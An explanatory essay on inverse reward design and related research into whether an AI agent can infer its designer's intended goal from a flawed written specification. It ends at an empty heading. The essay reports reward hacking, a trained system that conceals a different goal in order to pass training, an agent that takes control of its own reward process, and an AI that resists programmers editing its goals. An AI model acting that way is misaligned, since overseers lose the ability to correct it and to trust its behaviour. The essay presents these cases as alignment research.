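# Can an AI agent infer what its goal was meant to be from how the goal was written?

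## The question and the ideas it rests on

The goals people write for AI agents often differ from what they wanted. Since at least 2001, researchers have asked whether an agent could notice the difference and infer the intended goal from the written one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those and bases Rob's goal on its output. Then Rob meets lava, which Alice never thought of. The perception system has no category for lava, so it produces a meaningless classification. The goal turns that classification into an arbitrary score, and Rob may well drive in.

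We can distinguish three things in this story. The specification is the goal Rob received, a formula that scores terrain. The intended objective is what Alice wanted Rob to bring about, which includes staying out of lava, even though she never thought about lava. The generating process is everything that led from her objective to the formula: her wish for a quick trip, her belief about the terrain, the tests she ran, any revisions, and the omission of lava. Suppose a second engineer, who knows all about lava, writes the same formula for a heatproof robot. The specification is the same but the intended objective is different, and the formula doesn't show which engineer wrote it. To tell the two cases apart, an agent has to know something about how the formula came about.

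*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the designer knows the intended objective implicitly. Alice need not have written it down, or even have a complete list in her head. Nobody asked her whether lava is bad, but she would have agreed at once that it is.

### Reward functions and proxies

Alice writes her specification as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the number of steps the agent has, and the reward function. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple kind of reward function. Each state has features, such as whether a square is dirt or the target,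 and a person writes the goal by choosing a weight for each feature.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which software learns by itself how to collect as much reward as possible. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* recounts that it has produced programs that beat humans at chess and Go. A goal's author can also write it as a utility function, which scores whole outcomes, or as ordinary text. In each case, the mathematics of good planning takes the goal as given and contains no information about where it came from.

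An agent reads a specification literally when it pursues exactly what is written, whatever the author meant. The results can be absurd. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a far more capable system told to cure cancer, and notes that the task does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. He does not think such a system would be twisting its instructions. The instructions leave out things that matter, and a powerful search for the best solution will sacrifice whatever they leave out. DeepMind (2020) points out that a small error in the specification does more harm as the learner improves, because a strong learner may find an intricate, unwanted solution that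 a weaker one would have missed.

DeepMind uses "task specification" broadly, to include the environments in which developers train an agent. In the narrower usage, the specification is only the goal, and the training environment is part of the process that generated it. "Training environment" here means the situations the author had in mind or tested when writing the goal.

A proxy is a specification that people regard as an imperfect stand-in for the intended objective. Designers sometimes choose a proxy deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, who found that a designer may do best to give a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. For example, a robot that plans only a few steps ahead might need points for getting nearer to the target, even though nobody cares about nearness itself. In Alice's case,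 the designer is the one with limited abilities. An agent trying to reconstruct her objective would have to allow for both the departures from it that she made on purpose and those she would regret.

### Reasoning backwards from the written goal

Suppose Rob treats its reward function as evidence about what Alice wanted and no longer as the last word on the matter. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, and it needs two ingredients. One is a prior: how probable each candidate objective was before the agent looked at the specification. The other is an author model, which is the agent's assumption about how likely an author with a given intended objective is to write a given specification. For every candidate objective, the agent multiplies the two together. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one, and what it has is the posterior, its new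 set of probabilities. With O for the intended objective, S for the specification and E for the training environment, the rule is:

P(O | S, E) ∝ P(S | O, E) × P(O)

The left side is the probability that the author wanted O, given that she wrote S with E in mind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first factor is the author model and the second is the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their author model on one assumption, that authors tend to write specifications that produce what they consider good behaviour in the training environment. An author who liked grass would be unlikely to write a formula that keeps Rob off it, because that formula would have served her badly on the lawns she had in mind. Objectives on which grass is good therefore lose most of their probability.

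Three authors could, however, differ only in their attitude to lava: one dreads it, one doesn't care about it, and one wants Rob to seek it out. On terrain without lava, the same formula serves all three equally well. The author model therefore gives the formula the same probability under each of them, so the evidence doesn't change the prior on lava.

Rob learns that it should not trust the lava score in its own reward function. This is useful but modest, because Rob still does not know that lava is bad. To avoid lava, it would need either a prior under which unfamiliar terrain is probably dangerous or a policy of acting cautiously wherever its posterior is broad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added such a policy when they tried the method on a simulated robot.

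An author model can cover remarks as well as formulas. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sketched one for an AI whose programmers type in comments about what is and is not "Friendly", his word for the benevolent goals he wanted it to have. If something is Friendly, the programmers will probably say so and will almost never say the opposite. If it is not, they will very probably object. In either case they may say nothing, but because they are more likely to speak up about bad things than good ones, their silence is slight evidence that something is Friendly. Alice's silence about lava is not evidence either way, since she would have been silent whatever her feelings, and an AI needs a decent author model to tell these two kinds of silence apart.

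Inferring a goal from how it was written differs from inverse reinforcement learning, the better-known method of learning goals by watching behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes demonstrations, such as Alice steering Rob round the garden by hand, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that both approaches try to infer a reward function nobody can observe directly, but from different evidence. Inference from a written goal uses the goal statement and the circumstances in which it was written. The paper's example is a self-driving car whose designers wrote the reward function for clear weather; the agent should interpret the function with that weather in mind.

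Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that writing a reward function is a form of human behaviour, but conclude that it needs its own observation model because people make different mistakes when writing a goal than when demonstrating a task. A demonstrator brakes late or takes a corner badly, while the writer of a goal can forget a whole kind of terrain. The researchers regard learning from demonstrations and learning from written goals as complementary. Neither method would tell Rob much about lava if every demonstration had taken place on a lawn.

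### Three questions in one

The question "Can an agent infer what its author meant?" contains at least three questions, though people often argue about it as if it were one.

Whether the agent can draw the inference depends on the evidence, the author model and the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to the true objective or something close to it. There must also be a fact about what was intended. Soares raises the possibility that operators have poor insight into their own goals, and that "intention" may have no clean formal definition. If Alice has no settled view on how much grass a saved minute is worth, the agent cannot discover one by reasoning about her.

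Whether Rob acts on what it infers about Alice's wishes depends on the rule its engineers built in for choosing plans. If the rule is to maximise the reward function as written, Rob will use a correct belief about her wishes only where it helps to collect reward, just as it would use the position of the target. The design in *Inverse Reward Design* makes this question easy to overlook because the posterior feeds straight into the planner, so the engineers have already built the robot to act on what it infers.

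A specification is good evidence of the intended objective if its author was careful, and poor evidence if the author was careless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a number, β (beta), for how reliably the author picks specifications that serve the intended objective. When β is zero, the author picks at random, and the agent is left with its prior. But somebody also has to write the author model, choose the prior and build the planner that uses the posterior, and in practice these will be the same people who forgot about lava when they wrote the goal. The result depends on their ability at all of these tasks, but β measures only their ability to specify the goal.

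Whether an agent can infer what its authors meant is a separate question from whether it is motivated to do it. Even excellent authors might build an agent that understands them perfectly but has no motive to do what they meant. A well-motivated agent might have so little evidence of what they meant that it should stop and ask.

### Goals handed over and goals acquired

Alice gives Rob its goal directly. The reward function is an input to Rob's planner, so even if Rob treats the formula as a proxy, the formula itself is not in doubt. Many AI systems get their goals less directly. Developers reward the system for good behaviour during training, the training process adjusts the system in response, and the system ends up pursuing whatever goals those adjustments produced.

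The goal a trained system pursues may be one that nobody wrote. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can go wrong. In specification gaming, the specification has a flaw that its designers did not foresee, as Alice's does. In goal misgeneralisation, the specification can be correct, but the system still learns an undesired goal in training and pursues it competently in new situations.

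*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a red "expert" always took the right order, and the agent learned that following it earned rewards. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving. In another case, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask the user for the missing values before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

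No designer wrote the goals "follow the red agent" or "always ask something first". Systems with goals like these could still, in principle, infer the intended objective from the specification, but the specification may have little to do with what they are pursuing. Learning the intended objective does not by itself remove a goal that arose some other way.

Shah and colleagues imagine two advanced systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but is clever enough to know that acting against their intentions will bring a penalty. The second system has evidently worked out a good deal about what its designers want, and it uses that knowledge to pass for the first.

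### Four views of the inference

Four views have shaped the discussion. A person can consistently hold more than one of them, because they do not all address the same one of the three questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent can learn much of what its designer wanted by treating the goal specification as evidence and interpreting it in light of the training environment.

Yudkowsky (2002), in the mailing-list post *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, would extend the inference to the agent's whole origin, including the design of its goal system. The AI could then notice design errors through what Yudkowsky calls its "model of me as a fallible programmer".

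Soares holds that a system may work out exactly what its makers intended and still have no reason to act accordingly, unless they built it to do so.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and may then try to take control of that process. Their argument depends on a few assumptions.

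## The written goal as evidence of what its author wanted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the task of writing a goal, then use that description to infer what the writer wanted from the goal as written. They call the task the reward design problem, a name they take from Singh and others. It has four parts: the true reward function, which expresses the intended objective; a model of the world in which the designer expects the agent to work; the set of reward functions she could write down; and a prediction of what the agent would do under each of them. The designer, Alice, solves the problem if she picks the function that leads the agent, Rob, to score highest on her true reward function.

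In the inverse problem, Rob can see which function Alice picked but doesn't know the true reward. To infer it, Rob must already know the world she had in mind, the alternatives open to her, and how she expected a robot to behave. Whoever builds Rob therefore has to record the gardens Alice had in mind and give them to Rob along with the function.

### The author model and its inverse

Let w stand for the weights in the intended objective, such as the points Alice would really take off for each step on grass. Let f(S) stand for the feature counts that specification S produces in the training environment E: how many steps Rob would take on grass, on dirt and so on, averaged over the trips it might make. If we multiply each count by its true weight and add up the results, we get w · f(S), which is what Rob's behaviour would be worth to Alice. The author model gives the probability that she writes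 S:

P(S | w, E) ∝ exp(β × w · f(S))

The exponential makes better specifications more likely without ruling out poor ones. If one specification's results are worth a point more to Alice than another's, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write it when β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 2.

Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | S, E) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · f(S)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × w · f(S′)) over every specification S′ the author could have written. Dividing by it turns a score into a probability.

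A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose the training garden has two routes, one over the grass and one round by the path, and Alice can write a formula for either. She writes the one for the path. Rob considers three possible Alices, which he initially treats as equally probable. The first values the path route at 2 points and the grass route at 0, the second has those values reversed, and the third values both routes at 10. With β at 1 and no division, Rob would assign nearly all the probability to the third Alice, since exp(10) is about 22,000 and exp(2) is about 7. But she would have been just as likely to write the other formula. After the division, the probability of writing the path formula is 0.88 for the first Alice, 0.12 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Rob's posterior probabilities for the three are then roughly 59, 8 and 33 per cent.

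The specification affects this calculation only through f(S), the behaviour it produces in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, but, oddly, it means the method can ignore a number the author chose deliberately. Suppose Alice had thought of lava after all and given it minus 100, but had designed the formula for a garden with only lawns and paths. The method would discard her number just as it discards a meaningless one, because its model of the author doesn't include planning for situations outside the training environment.

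### Two ways to approximate the total

Z(w) is hard to compute because weights can take any value, so it is a total over infinitely many specifications, each of which requires solving a planning problem to find out what Rob would do. Statisticians can often sample from a posterior without knowing the constant that makes it add up to one, because that constant is the same for every candidate and cancels when candidates are compared. Z(w) doesn't cancel because it depends on the candidate. Statisticians call such problems "doubly intractable".

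Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited number of specifications at random, plans with each and adds up the results. The researchers found that including the candidate objective in the total helped.

The other approximation replaces the total over specifications with a total over trips, an idea from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In that method, a demonstrator with weights w makes a trip with feature counts f with probability exp(w · f) divided by the total of the same expression over all possible trips. If Rob had watched β trips, each with feature counts f(S), their joint probability would be exp(β × w · f(S)) divided by the trip total raised to the power β, which is the expression the approximation uses. In practice, Rob plans a route in the training garden with the reward function it received, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement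 learning as if Alice had demonstrated a trip with that route's feature counts β times. The number of imagined demonstrations, β, is larger when Rob assumes Alice is more skilled.

Turning the written goal into a set of demonstrations is slightly at odds with the researchers' view that writing a goal needs its own observation model. They find the conversion unsurprising because, on their account, a reward function only conveys which behaviour is good in the training environment. A planner computed the demonstrated trips, though, so they contain none of a human driver's late braking.

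### Planning when the goal is uncertain

If Rob uses the posterior only to choose the trip with the highest expected reward, it ignores most of what it has learned about its own uncertainty. A trip's average reward over many candidate objectives is the same as its reward under the average objective, so Rob plans as if it were certain of that average. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel, so it treats lava as ordinary ground and drives through it whenever that is the shorter way.

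*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns from demonstrations. The agent knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one, for which its starting belief has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it plans on the average reward, it crosses the unknown tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When it plans on the average minus two standard deviations, the value of the route across the tile drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

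Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more pessimistic rule. They drew a set of candidate objectives from the posterior and had Rob choose the trip that does best under whichever candidate is worst for it:

choose the trip that maximises the minimum, over the sampled w, of w · f(trip)

Rob can choose the worst-case candidate objective once for the whole trip or again at every step. Choosing at every step is more cautious, since one candidate can penalize lava and another grass, and it also proved considerably more robust. The researchers suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of objectives. To judge a whole trip, Rob needs a single sampled objective that contains the worst case for every type of terrain, whereas at each step it can use a different sample.

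Unlike planning by expected reward, worst-case planning depends on where zero lies. Suppose Rob must choose between waiting and driving on, and the engineers have encoded the features so that waiting scores zero under every objective. Rob will then drive on only if that beats waiting under all of the sampled objectives. If the engineers instead make driving on score zero, waiting faces the same test. The zero point in a set of features is usually arbitrary, so worst-case planning needs a reference point that somebody has chosen for a reason.

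The researchers compared three zero points. When Rob is very uncertain, using the starting state as zero makes it try to stay where it is, while using the average feature counts from training makes it try to do what it would have done in the training garden. The third option measures each trip against the other trips available. The training counts worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

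Even with a sensible reference point, this kind of planning avoids good things that are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Alice may find that acceptable in a garden, but it would be a bigger problem for an agent whose job is largely to deal with new situations.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps called Lavaland, where Rob moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which Rob touched lava, comparing robots that took the written reward literally with robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning.

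In the simplest version, Rob had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, which was missing from the training map. This version tested for side effects, meaning harm from something the author left out.

Another version tested for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a measure that no longer matches what it was supposed to measure. Rob had two sensors, and in training both correctly identified grass, dirt and the target. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that literally followed a reward based on the first sensor might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The inferring robot had no reason to prefer one sensor, since a reward function based on either would have worked equally well in training. It planned for the worst case, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. In both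 versions, it touched lava less often than the literal robot.

The researchers then replaced the terrain indicators. Rob instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and nothing marked lava as a type. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a formula to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to predict the score directly from the 50 numbers. The inferring robot again avoided lava, and its results were much like those in the simpler versions. In the other condition, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attached the scores to the labels. Every method did much worse. On a map with several lava squares, there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one of them as target, and the inference had only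 the classifier's labels to work with.

The method was weakest in the classifier condition. That condition most resembles the method's motivating example, the story of Alice, who also based Rob's goal on the output of a perception system.

No person wrote a goal in any of these experiments. The researchers picked the reward functions at random in the versions with indicators and set them by hand in the others. The results are evidence about what a robot can do with the posterior, not about whether people write goals the way the author model assumes. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the inference, because the literal robot lacked both the inference and the cautious planner. The researchers had chosen the planner's settings in an earlier comparison that used the same side-effect and reward-hacking features.

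They acknowledge further limits. The inference has to solve planning problems explicitly, which becomes a bottleneck in complex environments. The author model treats errors as independent, so it cannot represent an author who makes the same mistake every time. The reward functions are also linear, meaning each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. If Rob saw terrain as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no set of weights on those three numbers would express what Alice wants. Linear rewards remain common, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes them as a simplification that keeps reward inference tractable.

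### What the author could have said

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how listeners interpret words in light of the context and what the speaker might have said instead. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that some aren't. The words don't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. In one family of models of such inferences, the speaker chooses words that would give the right idea to an imaginary listener who takes them literally, and the real listener works back from those words to the speaker's meaning.

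In inverse reward design, the literal listener is a robot that maximises whatever reward function it receives. Alice is the speaker, and Rob infers what she wanted from the formula she wrote. The other specifications in Z(w) are the ones she could have written but didn't.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) turned the comparison into a working model in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, which simulates an expert advising a novice mushroom picker. The expert can give an instruction, such as to pick a particular mushroom, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth minus 2. The expert's choice depends on the horizon, which is the number of mushroom patches the advice has to serve. An expert who considers only the current patch often gives an instruction. When the horizon is longer than two patches, the simulated experts use only descriptions.

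When the picker knows the expert's horizon, meaning how many patches the expert had in mind, inferring the expert's values is the same calculation as inverse reward design. This worked better than taking the advice literally, especially when the expert had a short horizon. But when the expert was thinking of one patch and the picker assumed more, the picker read too much into the advice and did worse than a literal listener. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the picker infer the horizon together with the values, which made the picker's conclusions more tentative.

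When Alice assigned minus 100 to lava, she was thinking about places beyond her training garden. Rob would need to recognise this to know that the number was worth keeping, but inverse reward design takes as given which environments she had in mind.

The follow-up, *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), examined 2,772 utterances by human participants. Pragmatic interpretation helped substantially with instructions but slightly reduced the average reward from descriptions. The researchers note that their pragmatic listener did not preserve the literal truth of a description. A reward function assigns values to features, which makes it more like a description than an instruction. Foraging advice is very different from engineering, and the loss was marginal, but the result gives some reason to doubt that interpretation always improves on what an author wrote.

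### Getting more out of the author

When Alice hands over a finished formula, Rob learns which behaviour she considers best in training but very little about how she ranks the rest. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice designs a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the formula until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later, the assistant buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

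The proposed remedy is to offer Alice a small choice of reward functions. In the example, she sees two that ignore stops, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her ideal flight, but when she chooses the daytime one, the assistant learns something it could not have learned from her finished formula. If there are ten possible formulas and Alice always chooses perfectly, asking for her favourite has only ten possible outcomes, whereas comparing them in pairs can establish which of more than 3.6 million possible rankings is hers. The algorithm looks for questions that Alice would find easy but whose answers it cannot predict. Small menus also make Z(w) quick to compute, since the total covers only the formulas on offer.

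In simulations, even randomly chosen small menus led to better plans than the original method after about five questions, although large menus did better at first. The simulated Alice answered exactly as the author model predicts, and the algorithm knew her β, neither of which would be true of a real Alice. The researchers also tested the algorithm, which assumed a linear objective, on one in which features interact. It became confident but still planned badly, so an agent that defers to its authors only while it is unsure could stop deferring while its plans are still bad.

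A menu cannot help with a feature that is missing from the training environment, as the researchers acknowledge. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose new environments as well. The designer writes a reward function, the robot searches a large collection of situations for the one where her next revision would be most informative, and she revises the function to account for it. The robot treats each revision as further evidence about what she wants. In a simplified driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found more difficult test cases and improved the design faster. The collection must cover whatever the robot will meet, because the robot cannot show the designer a hazard such as lava if nobody has put it in the simulator.

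*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* makes goals easier to specify by letting designers write a separate formula for each environment. A single formula that has to work in five environments is hard to tune, because a change that improves behavior in one often worsens it in another. For each candidate objective, the robot multiplies the probabilities that the designer would write each of the five formulas if that objective were the true one. This assumes that each formula depends only on the objective and its own environment, which is false if the designer forgets the same thing in all five.

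In this study, unlike those above, people wrote the goals. Thirty participants recruited online set weights for a grid world, and sixty did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Writing a separate formula for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single formula for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. The resulting plans had 69.8 per cent less regret, the true reward a plan loses compared with the best possible plan.

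A less prominent comparison in the grid-world study bears more directly on inference. The researchers also treated the single formulas people had written as evidence of what those people wanted, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose. This led to lower regret than using the same formulas literally, though separate formulas still did better. The robots planned with the average of the posterior and had no worst-case rule, so inference alone can evidently help when new environments contain familiar features in new arrangements. The average did not help with lava because the training data contained no information about it.

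To measure regret, however, the researchers had to show participants the robot's intended path on a screen and ask for a formula that would produce it. Unlike Alice, the participants did not have to work out what they wanted before expressing it.

In further studies, separate formulas did best when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two types or all five, the methods performed about equally well. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

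### When the evidence conflicts

A robot that combines several kinds of evidence by multiplying probabilities can go wrong if it has misunderstood one of them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or she may mean it but give in to temptation. If the robot trusts both her words and her habits, every hypothesis about what she wants will make one of them very improbable.

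Bayes' rule then goes wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if Alice wanted cake, her habits would have a probability of 96 per cent and her words 0.1 per cent, that these figures are reversed for toast, and that both are 4 per cent for pasta. The products are 0.00096 for cake, 0.00096 for toast and 0.0016 for pasta. If the robot initially considered all three equally likely, it now considers pasta the most likely, at about 45 per cent, though nothing Alice said or did pointed to it.

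Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to fall back on a broader range of possibilities. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with two reward functions inferred from different sources. It simulates the behaviour each would produce, mixes the two behaviours in varying proportions and looks for reward functions that explain the mixtures. The researchers prove that following any reward function found this way does at least as well, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals. The guarantee is modest, since both originals may be bad.

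An example in a simulated kitchen shows what the guarantee does not cover. Two sources each give a robot a reward function for what Alice wants. One gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gives 3 for toast and none for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both require dough, but making dough uses up the flour the robot needs for pasta. If each source is right about what to do in some circumstances, the robot should make dough and wait for more information. If each source has one reward weight wrong, Alice may care for neither cake nor toast, and the robot should save the flour. The standard method makes the dough, while a variant that allows for errors in individual weights saves the flour. To choose between the methods, the engineer again needs a model of the author, in this case of how the sources are likely to have gone wrong.

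### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research shares the starting point of inverse reward design more often than its method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the reward function a person has written and uses that person's judgements about pairs of behaviours to correct it only where it gives too high a score. The algorithm does not infer why the person wrote the function that way.

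*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, but it assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. Inverse reward design can infer the true reward because the proxy is linked to the environment its author had in mind.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a posterior over goals to language models. It compares the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model and infers a range of reward functions that could explain the difference. Training the original model on the average of these functions reportedly reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Because the method relies on behaviour, it recovers the goal that training appears to have instilled. It does not show whether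 the people who chose the toxicity measure wanted something else.

The written goal is now often a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy version of the user's intention, which also includes unstated requirements and alternatives the user has already rejected. Alice's omission of lava would fit that description well. In *RDA* (2026), a system receives a person's instruction and writes the reward function that will train another agent. To reason backwards from its reward function, the trained agent would need author models for both the system that wrote the function and the person who gave the instruction.

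## Reasoning from the whole history of the agent's making

Inverse reward design lets Rob doubt its formula but nothing else about itself. Suppose Alice writes a good formula, but an engineer flips a sign in the planner, which then looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. Rob could know exactly what Alice wanted and still drive into the lava. The flipped sign is part of Rob's history, just as the omission of lava was, so an agent that knew enough about how it was made might catch both mistakes.

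Yudkowsky first stated this idea in full in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which includes four short imaginary scenes. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. He protests that he meant something else. The first AI takes its goal as fixed and continues because revising the goal would mean fewer copies. The second has a patch that makes it pursue the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain. The third knows that its goals should result from what a sane version of the programmer wants. It accepts the correction, but it has already converted the Midwest. The fourth stops to think first. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer.

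The design that Yudkowsky hoped would behave like the fourth AI has three layers.

### The goal as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky calls the first layer "external reference semantics". The AI treats its specification as a hypothesis about something outside itself, which the programmers know about and can describe imperfectly. This changes how it responds when they want to edit the specification. If an AI considers its three goals correct by definition and its programmers decide to delete one, it resists because it predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it resists but only two if it gives in. If it instead regarded the three goals as its best guess so far, it would treat the programmers' decision as evidence about whether the guess was right.

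Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fulfilling the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies the two to get an 81 per cent chance that the plan achieves what the programmers were trying to describe. (This treats the two chances as independent and ignores plans that succeed by luck under a wrong description.) Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choices, because it lowers the value of nearly every plan equally, but it does matter for plans that would stop the AI from learning more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of settling on the right version of its goal if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it can then carry out either version with 90 per cent reliability, its overall chance of success is 81 per cent if it asks and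 45 per cent if it doesn't.

Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough to produce this behaviour. An AI could have a number attached to each goal, which certain typed remarks raise or lower, but have no concept of anything the remarks are about. Yudkowsky points out that such an AI just has goals of varying strength, even if the strengths are called probabilities. The signals that adjust the numbers would probably become its real goal.

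### The reasons behind the goal

The second layer, "shaper/anchor semantics", gives the AI the authors' reasons as well as their conclusions. A shaper is anything in their thinking that produced part of the goal or altered another shaper. Examples are a belief in equality and the more basic habit of expecting a reason before treating two people differently. An anchor marks a point where an author thinks something is right or wrong but isn't sure they know all the reasons, and the AI is meant to look for them.

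An AI that knows the reasons behind an instruction can correct the instruction if one of those reasons is wrong. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people argue over which side of the road to drive on, although both sides ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from that planet tells a traffic AI that cars ought to keep left. The AI works out that the programmer wanted to prevent accidents and believed that driving on the left was safer. If that belief is false, the AI can replace it, keep the aim of preventing accidents, and send the cars to the right, which it could not do if it had received only the instruction.

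Knowing the reasons behind instructions also helps an AI handle cases the instructions don't cover. Programmers give another traffic AI a separate instruction for every vehicle except vehicle 4,145, each time telling it to get the vehicle to its destination at 40 miles an hour. If the AI knows that the programmers based these instructions on an unwritten general rule, it can infer that 40 is probably right for vehicle 4,145 too. Even if a programmer then typed 39 for that vehicle, with a stated confidence of 0.001 per cent, the AI would still consider 40 more likely.

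The same reasoning can weaken an instruction. Programmers who are afraid of leaving something out may mark dozens of actions as forbidden for reasons unknown. The AI will correctly conclude that these warnings all come from the programmers' nervousness. If it has independent reasons to think the nervousness is misplaced, it will discount all the warnings at once, however strongly the programmers worded them.

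As the agent follows the reasons back in this way, it gradually stops looking for the intended objective. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to rely on causes of moral judgement that almost all humans share and to filter out the individual programmer's personality. He expected that two very different programmers using this design would end up with AIs whose philosophies were much closer to each other than the programmers' own were. If a programmer wanted to rule the world and wrote a flawless specification for doing so, that would still count as an error under this design.

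### Causal validity

The third layer, "causal validity semantics", applies the same approach to the agent's code and design. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of an AI typing the word "friendly". After "f" and "r", an unplanned event puts a "q" on the screen. The AI checks whether the "q" might be an improvement, finds no reason to think so, deletes it and types "i". He calls whatever produced the "q" an extraneous cause because it broke the causal chain between the plan and its result.

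An AI can regard its own origin as a chain of this kind, leading from what the programmers wanted, through what they designed and typed, to the system now running. Typos, bugs and stray particles that flip a bit in memory are all extraneous causes. Yudkowsky also counts bad design, where the programmers wrote the code they meant to write but it doesn't do what they pictured. Rob's flipped sign would be an easy case. The programmers could even decide that causal validity semantics was a mistake, and the AI should ideally be able to agree with them and rewrite itself accordingly.

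This reasoning rests on what Yudkowsky calls the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." If a goal entered the system through a memory fault, it has no more validity than the fault. The AI would need a reason to adopt the fault as its own, and Yudkowsky argues that it would lack the human tendency to invent one.

Yudkowsky admits that the rule, which forbids anything invalid from having a valid effect, leads to a regress. There were no valid causes soon after the Big Bang, but there were some later, perhaps once humans arrived, so something invalid must have had a valid effect. He answers that anyone who applies the rule without limit will abolish every purpose, including their purpose in applying it. He would have the AI use its whole philosophy to judge each part, and he suggests that it might have to limit itself to errors it can definitely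 identify. He says he is "still slightly shaky on this part".

The regress matters little for the simpler uses of the idea. To recognise a typing slip, an AI only has to compare what the programmer meant to type with what appeared. It doesn't need to know where all validity comes from. The regress becomes a serious problem when the AI judges the programmers' own values, because it then needs a standard that doesn't come from them.

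### When the programmers are horrified

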